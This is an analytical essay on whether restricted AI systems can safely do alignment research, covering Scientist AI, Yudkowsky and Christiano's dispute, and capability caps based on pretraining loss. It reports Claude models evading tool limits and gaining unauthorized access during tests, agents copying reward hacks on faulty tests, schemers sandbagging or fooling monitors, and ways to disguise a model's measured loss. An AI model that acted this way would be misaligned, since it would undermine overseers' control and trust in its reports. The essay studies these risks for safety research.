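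In alignment research, having a human approve every step may waste time if an experiment has a reliable automatic test. Without such a test, the result may be useful only because a human reviewed the work.

Branwen calls the third premise a "trivial proof", provided the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof establishes that the best possible agent performs at least as well as the best possible tool. But a developer choosing between real systems also needs evidence that they are safe, which is harder to get for a system that can act.

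The fourth premise is the most important for research. Suppose a model begins to misbehave when a training setting passes an unknown value between 0 and 1. Finding that value to within a thousandth would take roughly a thousand tests at random settings. A system that chooses each setting after seeing the last result can halve the range every time, so it needs only ten tests. Branwen gives many other examples, from networks that choose which parts of an image to examine to robots that can't learn to grip because random movements almost never succeed. Data from experts has a similar weakness, since experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave few examples of what happens after them.

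These examples show that letting a system make choices is useful, but choices differ greatly in what they can affect. A program can't do much harm by picking the next image to study. Developers could let a system choose freely among training examples, limit its choice of experiments to an approved list, and require a person's permission for anything else. Large language models also gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read.

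But learning from fixed text doesn't prevent agency either. Branwen considered the worry that a tool might plan like an agent mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, imitated agents well. *Tools want to become agents* adds that even an obedient planning tool might recommend being made into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan and the AI itself is the most powerful resource available, the best plan may be to let the AI act.

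### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a broad system that would explain and predict without having aims of its own. One intended use is as a research tool for building more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can affect the world. It plans to limit the last two and make the system as intelligent as possible.

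*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The system would first convert its training data, so that a claim such as "this model is safe" becomes "the company wrote that this model is safe". Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as established facts. The Predictor, a neural network, would then estimate how likely the original claim is to be true, given that somebody made it.

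For example, suppose half of all models are safe, and companies call their models safe 95% of the time when they are and 85% of the time when they aren't. A text predictor that had to guess what a company would write should expect the word "safe" 90% of the time. Scientist AI would be answering a different question, and the company's statement would raise its estimate that the model is safe only from 50% to about 53%:

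(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer would suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor would estimate the probability of each statement and combine these estimates. People could read the statements that led to the answer.

Every training signal would come from a fixed collection of data, so training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. This matters because a forecaster who earned a bonus whenever a forecast came true might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Unlike MONA, this training would also not reward an overseer's approval, which removes a reason to flatter the overseer.

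Finally, a guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the increase was too large. It would measure the increase in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. With a threshold of 1, the system could give an answer that raised the chance from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70, but not one that raised it to 3%, an increase of 1.12. But ten permitted answers that each added 0.70 would raise the chance from 1% to about 92%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require a limit on the harm from all answers combined, and they leave open how to enforce it.

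### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, a Predictor's numbers are random. R is the largest share of these untrained Predictors that would be dangerous, among those that fit the data about equally well. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

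Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot took 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, and 1% of Predictors would make any particular mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, a single tendency to underrate a certain kind of harm could produce all 10,000 mistakes.

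Nobody can calculate C or R directly. The proof assumes that both are small, and the rest is simple algebra. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, which is a good reason to prefer this kind of training but doesn't give a value for C. The Predictor might also hold beliefs that it never expresses in words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly addressed. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build with the Predictor.

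LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In one sense this follows from the design, since a Predictor that deceived people about harm would be less accurate. But the conclusion doesn't establish whether the system would be as capable as an ordinary model built with the same money and computing power. Converting the data and checking explanations use resources, and withholding answers can make the system less useful. The paper treats competitive performance as a separate matter.

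The comparison will have to wait for a working system. The 2026 paper specifies what the data conversion should achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. LawZero received computing resources from NVIDIA in July 2026 to train and test the main components, and announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that monitors other companies' models and blocks harmful actions.

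### Whether research requires an agent

Scientific research involves deciding what to try as well as making predictions. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes an AI scientist called Albert that explicitly divides this work among components. One component makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third, the Director, chooses which hypothesis to test next.

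In the Scientist AI design, separate code that people can inspect would choose which experiment to run. The code could use the Predictor to estimate what each experiment would probably reveal and then choose the most informative one, so the Predictor would not need a preference for any result. Suppose two explanations of a model's behaviour are equally likely. An experiment that would certainly separate them provides one bit of information. One that would come out positive 60% of the time under the first explanation and 40% under the second provides only about 0.03 bits, so the code would choose the other experiment.

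Research therefore requires choices, but the trained network doesn't have to make them. However, code that repeatedly chooses experiments is pursuing a goal, and the most informative experiment may be dangerous. For example, the best way to find out whether a model would escape might be to give it a chance. The guardrail would have to block such experiments, and the safety proof doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor. A person could instead choose from a ranked list of experiments, which would be slower but still much faster than working without the predictions.

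Such a Predictor might help most where current agents are weak. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would have benefited more from an honest estimate of how strongly an experiment supported its conclusion than from extra help with the work.

### Which parts of alignment research could be separated

Some of the work, such as checking formal proofs, needs neither broad knowledge nor goals. The following division is a judgement based on what each task requires:

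| Task | Knowledge it requires | What could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | The rules of logic | An ordinary program |
| Finding a proof | Mathematics | A STEM AI |
| Running an experiment that people have specified | Programming and how to train models | A bounded service |
| Searching for inputs that make a model misbehave | That model's weaknesses | A narrow agent, cut off from other systems |
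| Predicting whether a safety method will work | AI, people and the history of similar methods | A broad predictor |
| Choosing what to study and deciding whether a system is deceptive | All of this, and good judgement | People, with a broad predictor's advice |

Automating the first three tasks could save researchers a lot of time, and restricting the systems that do them should make those systems only slightly less useful. The boundary still needs care, because a service that trains models on request could produce a dangerous one if the request is careless. The fourth task suits a system like a Go program, which can pursue its goal without restraint as long as it can affect only the copy of the model under test.

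The last two rows contain most of the work that current agents do badly, and a narrow system would fail at that work because it would lack the necessary knowledge. A broad predictor would have that knowledge, including everything it would need to deceive its users, so its safety would depend entirely on whether its developers had prevented it from having goals.

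## Whether an AI below superintelligence is still dangerous

The third premise of the case for a workable range is that a restricted system capable of alignment research would be much less dangerous than an unrestricted superintelligence. Although this sounds almost true by definition, an AI with only ordinary expert ability could still steal secrets or sabotage a project, as human experts can, possibly in thousands of copies.

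### Yudkowsky's denial

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that no system weak enough to be safe is strong enough to matter. An edited version of his argument, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, runs roughly as follows:

1. About two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do so.
2. A safe system therefore achieves little unless somebody uses it to stop the others. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal use".
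3. Stopping them takes great power. If a weak AI were enough, people could probably manage without one.
4. An AI with that much power is safe only if its design keeps it safe, like the core of a nuclear reactor. Weakness no longer protects anyone.
5. Developers can't find a safe design by trial and error at that level, because the first serious failure would kill everyone, and many of the problems won't appear in weaker systems.

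Yudkowsky illustrates how much power he means with the example of destroying every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and considers it a mild overestimate of what would be necessary. He points out that a sponge is also perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

Alignment research doesn't fit this argument neatly. It isn't a pivotal use, since knowing how to build a safe AI doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. But a research system only has to make discoveries. It doesn't need the power to stop rivals, because people could deal with them by other means, such as laws. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a capability-limited research system would be enough by itself, but it doesn't show that such a system would be useless or too dangerous to run.

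Another of Yudkowsky's points does apply to research. He argues that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't be as confident about a plan from an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. On this view, people can't reliably check a hostile system once it reaches expert level.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, without any single act having to be pivotal. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow. He expects AI to become useful for alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous, because its ability to propose ideas and find problems with them can improve gradually. Like Leike and Lindner,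 he also thinks that checking research is much easier than inventing it. He agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn beforehand, for example by studying deception in systems too weak to do much damage with it.

Christiano stated most of these disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them, and he conceded a lot. He expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. According to a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, the specific difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people.

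Carlsmith doubts that making a human-level alignment researcher safe is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence. He expects a superintelligence to be more likely to scheme and better at distorting the tests that might reveal its scheming. It would also find strategies that no person had considered, and people would have more trouble supervising it or keeping harmful options out of its reach. These are differences of degree, so an expert-level system could pose all the same problems in a milder form.

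Events so far fit Christiano's view better than the view that the range is empty. In 2026, Anthropic's agents repaired known faults in models without causing anything close to a catastrophe. But those tasks had a score to improve, and the range would also have to include tasks without one.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organization. A quality superintelligence thinks much better than people do, roughly as people think better than other animals. A cap on the quality of an AI's thinking rules out only the third form.

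Copies of an AI exactly as good as a top human researcher could work all 168 hours of the week. If 50 people each spent 40 hours a week reviewing the copies' output, and each needed one minute to skim an hour's worth of expert work, they could skim 120,000 hours' worth a week.

| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Hours' worth of expert work per week | Share the reviewers can skim |
|---|---|---|---|
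| 50 | 1 times | 8,400 | All of it |
| 500 | 5 times | 420,000 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 20 times | 16.8 million | 0.7% |

Even the top row is equivalent to 210 extra researchers working 40 hours a week, and the bottom row is equivalent to 420,000 with almost nobody monitoring them.

Suppose that finding a way into a well-defended computer network would take one expert five years, or 10,400 working hours. An AI no more inventive than that expert, working around the clock at human speed, would need 62 weeks. If it ran 20 times faster, it would need about three weeks, and 100 copies running at that speed would need about five hours if they could divide the work evenly.

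Christiano likewise expected AI to transform the world well before it understood more than people do, because it would be fast and cheap. He originally added that such systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but withdrew this claim after a reader questioned it, because the systems would probably still be worse than people in many ways.

That correction matters for the workable range because speed and numbers help most when wrong answers are easy to detect. An attacker can usually tell quickly whether a break-in has worked, but it takes much longer to establish whether an argument about a future system is sound. Adding copies could therefore increase the danger faster than it increases progress on the hardest alignment problems. Developers who cap quality would also need to limit speed and numbers, and based on the table, they appear able to do so and still get a great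 deal of work.

### An expert-level system that schemes

An AI that schemes at expert level would resemble a spy employed by the laboratory. It might copy its own parameters to an outside computer, hide a flaw in a security tool, or steer the training of the next model towards its own aims. Unlike most spies, it could work alongside thousands of other AIs that share those aims.

Identical copies also help the developers, because catching one of them reveals something about all the others. Suppose a monitor notices any one act of sabotage only 5% of the time. If the AI sabotages 100 experiments, and the chances are independent, the monitor has a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. If the AI acts only once, it has a 95% chance of going undetected. Monitoring is a reasonable defence against repeated sabotage but a poor one against a single act that nobody can undo, such as stealing the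 parameters, so developers have to make that kind of act impossible in advance.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, including about how capable it is. Christiano replied that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities. He also expected a system trained for research to be better at research than at manipulating people. Both replies seem weaker for alignment than for other fields. Training can't penalize a model for holding back on conceptual work if the overseer can't tell good conceptual work from mediocre work. Alignment research can also involve studying deception, and a model that does this learns about manipulation too.

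Limits on access would help most against theft. Readable reasoning would help as long as the model can't plan without writing its reasoning down. A lower cap on ability would make the model err more often. MONA would stop training from rewarding long schemes, but it wouldn't remove aims the model already had. Narrowing the model's knowledge would remove much of what it needs for the work.

None of these would prevent a schemer from deliberately doing bad research, because people have asked it to produce that research. Catching this requires independent checks, by people or by a model with a different origin. Such checks are necessary anyway because honest research agents make mistakes.

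### Harm without scheming

AI systems can also cause trouble without a hidden plan. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

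Anthropic considered four other incidents much more serious. In these incidents, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

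These models were well below superintelligence. Readable reasoning might not have prevented the break-ins, since a model that believes it is in a simulation can explain its plan openly and then carry it out on a real system. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented them, but Anthropic mistakenly thought it had done so. Access restrictions depend on the people and software that apply them. They also make a system less useful, although a laboratory could limit this loss by giving a research system a saved copy of the literature instead of the live web.

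### Cheating that spreads through a group

An alignment project would probably use many agents that read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects their behaviour in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognized particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had nearly always cheated.

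Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the faulty one. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this increase to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

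The record then made things much worse. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Differences in training may explain this, but Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

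Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. One likely reason is that every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed the agents a method that worked.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

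Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Each network included one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest. After three more rounds, 30% of the remaining agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the networks' second problem, however, every agent followed the rule. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came while the cheat was still unlabelled, but 82% did when it came after the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

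Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw, and cheating on them harms nobody. More worryingly, a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen a mostly obedient model and learned very little about how a team of them would behave, so evidence that one restricted agent is safe may not apply to a thousand of them.

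A cap on ability wouldn't solve this problem, since two small open models with about 8 billion parameters also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. MONA changes how developers train a model, so it doesn't control what the finished model picks up from other agents. Restricting what agents can see of one another's work would help more, but it would also remove much of the benefit of using a team. To lose less of that benefit, Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. This depends on having good hidden tests, so it would protect the measurable parts of alignment research better than the conceptual parts.

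### Research skills that also build stronger AI

As Leike warned, the skills that make a system useful for alignment research can also speed up the development of stronger AI. A system with no bad aims could use them that way because somebody asked it to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI development at the company has already sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about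 80% of the acceleration.

The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

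Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't examine its reasons. They have a rough estimate of the current speed of AI R&D and little basis for judging whether it will rise again. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

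The redactions can also hide how close a company is to its own limits. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

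Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. Some of the work was becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Both findings could be correct. The companies may use AI differently, and a large speed-up in one part of the work can have little effect on the whole. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only by a limited amount. If that other work takes half of a researcher's time and nobody can shorten it, even instant coding would at most double output. Neither source is ideal, since Google was assessing itself and METR depended on Anthropic for its data.

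METR's estimate is also relevant to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Anthropic may now be near that doubling, but METR measured progress in capability, not in alignment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Alignment research has fewer such tasks, so it could fall behind capability research even at a company that used the same AI for both.

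### Limiting the system and limiting the project

Most restrictions on an AI do not prevent it from helping to build an unrestricted successor. An AI that is trained with MONA, stays close to human behaviour and is entirely open about its reasoning could still write excellent training code for such a successor. A service that only checks formal proofs would contribute much less to this work, but also much less to alignment. Lowering the system's overall ability has the same drawback.

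Developers would also have to limit what they use the system for. Suppose a laboratory improving its models at the normal pace would spend two years in the workable range before its systems became too dangerous. Suppose also that its AI can double the pace of capability research but speed up alignment research by only 50%, because so much alignment work is hard to score.

| How the laboratory uses its AI | Time in the workable range | Alignment research completed, at the normal human pace |
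|---|---|---|
| For neither kind of research | 2 years | 2 years' worth |
| For both | 1 year | 1.5 years' worth |
| For alignment only | 2 years | 3 years' worth |

The laboratory uses the same system with the same restrictions in the last two rows. Using it for both kinds of research leaves less alignment work finished than not using it. Using it only for alignment finishes twice as much. If the system sped up alignment research more than capability research, using it for both would also be better than not using it.

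A laboratory might approve only certain kinds of task, limit the computing power that the system can use to train other models, and control who receives its results. The limit on tasks would be hard to enforce. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better product and a better tool for building the next model. A thief who obtained the model's parameters could ignore every rule about its use and might be able to remove its restrictions with further training.

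A laboratory that uses its own AI only for alignment work cannot prevent a rival from using a similar one to build something stronger. Yudkowsky's argument begins with those rivals, and they are a large part of why some people want developers to jointly slow down or cap capability.

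## Caps on overall capability and who bears their cost

If every leading developer accepted the same cap on ability, none would have to worry that a rival was building something stronger. A cap is the least targeted of the restrictions because developers can set one without knowing which kind of training or knowledge makes an AI dangerous. But they have to agree on a measure of ability, and they all have to give up everything above the limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss as the measure, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training.

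### How pretraining loss works

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers show the model the first three words and note the probability it gives to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a long test text and calculate

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the negative natural logs of those probabilities are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

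OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, its test text has been internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the results, although he acknowledged that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. The last two columns below follow from his approximate figures:

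| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The change from 37% to 47% looks modest for such a large difference in what the models can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This makes it hard to choose a ceiling in advance. Developers know that 0.76 was low enough for major mathematics only because a model has already reached it.

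Loss still has advantages as a measure of capability. The same test can stay useful for years, whereas models eventually get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark. Loss also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models anywhere. Loss has also predicted models' abilities, at least before later training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tasks if their losses were the same, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level.

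OpenAI's figures also suggest there is little time to choose a number. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one.

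Some of this acceleration may come from how it is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones did. OpenAI also says its test text is small. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download and found that the type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference to the results.

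### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The first milestone would concern monitoring.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because an AI vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

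Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit should be, and they name no outside body to verify or enforce it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on their essay, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". The criticism is harsh but understandable, because a company that can raise its own limit whenever it is confident isn't giving up much. A limit tied to a milestone that outsiders could check would be a much stronger commitment. Developers may already have a place to negotiate one, since Altman says that they have agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could help.

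*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability. A floor on pretraining loss might therefore limit how much a model can work out silently, while still letting it solve harder problems by reasoning longer in writing. That combination would suit alignment research well.

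Silent reasoning depends on a model's architecture as well as its loss. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped transformer", which passes text through the same layers several times before writing anything. This lets it do more silent reasoning than its number of layers would suggest.

### Kaplan's comparison

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work with others on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. He compared four of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

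| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, which raised the score by up to 22 points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly through better pretraining, which lowered the loss but raised the score by only 10 points. If developers had agreed on a ceiling of 0.89, they could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

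Other models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 on the same index with hardly any change in loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time must have come from later training. A cap set at GPT-4's loss would have done very little to limit that progress.

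### Making a model look worse

Kaplan next objects, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a developer could easily raise the measured loss without making the model any weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter because it gives the right token a probability of zero.

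A developer could also use a more discreet method, such as training the model to reserve 4% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token. If the model's true loss is 0.76, its measured loss rises by −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, to 0.80. The developer can remove this behavior in later training and restore the model's full performance. An inspector with full access would probably notice a token that never appears in real text, but might not notice an unusual mixture of training data that had a similar effect.

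Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their figures. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token and the one that divides it into 90 has a loss of 0.89. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. But each company also tests on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. To compare the models fairly, an independent tester would have to run the same secret text through every company's raw pretrained model.

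### Progress under a fixed loss

Even if developers followed it honestly, a cap based on pretraining loss would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov estimated the slowdown from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a simple formula that predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year as later training improved. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

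A laboratory that would otherwise spend two years in the workable range might then have nearly four, or between 2.7 and 5.7 years given the margin of error. That is a lot of extra time for alignment research, but in practice a cap on loss would only delay the laboratory from leaving the range.

Ivanov doesn't know whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. It comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. If they could improve only the later stage, they would presumably move money and researchers there, and progress might slow by much less than half. But it might slow by more than half if reinforcement learning soon stops producing gains in models whose pretraining has stopped improving.

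### The kind of training a cap would encourage

Kaplan's remaining objection is that shift of effort, and it is the most troubling one for anyone who wants to combine restrictions. Many of the other restrictions, including MONA and the KL penalty, are meant to limit what reinforcement learning can do to a model. A ceiling on pretraining loss would restrict the imitation of human text but not reinforcement learning, so developers who wanted a more capable model would have a strong reason to use more reinforcement learning.

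Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, tasks with a way of scoring the result, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. More environments mean more chances for a faulty one to get through. It is still uncertain how much worse the resulting models would be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to measure which pressures in this training make misaligned traits more common. The paper notes that qualitative arguments dominate the current discussion.

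Kaplan's warning and draganover's evidence point in opposite directions. Better pretraining makes a model better at reasoning silently, while more reinforcement learning gives it more opportunities to learn to cheat. Cheating seems the easier problem to deal with if the model still has to write down its reasoning, because a monitor might see it. But very heavy reinforcement learning could teach a model to write misleading reasoning, leaving developers with both problems. A ceiling on loss would make more sense alongside a limit on how developers use reinforcement learning, such as MONA's rule against crediting an action with later rewards, though that limit would be much harder to express as a single number.

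Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. Even with extensive access to Anthropic, METR was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on the speed-up. A finished model might also deliberately underperform on a capability test. This is less of a worry with loss, because testers read the probabilities directly from a model that nobody has yet trained to pursue anything.

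### Paying alone or together

Every ceiling has a cost, and a company that accepts one by itself pays much more than a company whose rivals accept it too. Here is an invented example, showing one company's yearly revenue in billions of dollars:

| | Its rival accepts the ceiling | Its rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The company accepts the ceiling | 45 | 20 |
| The company doesn't | 80 | 50 |

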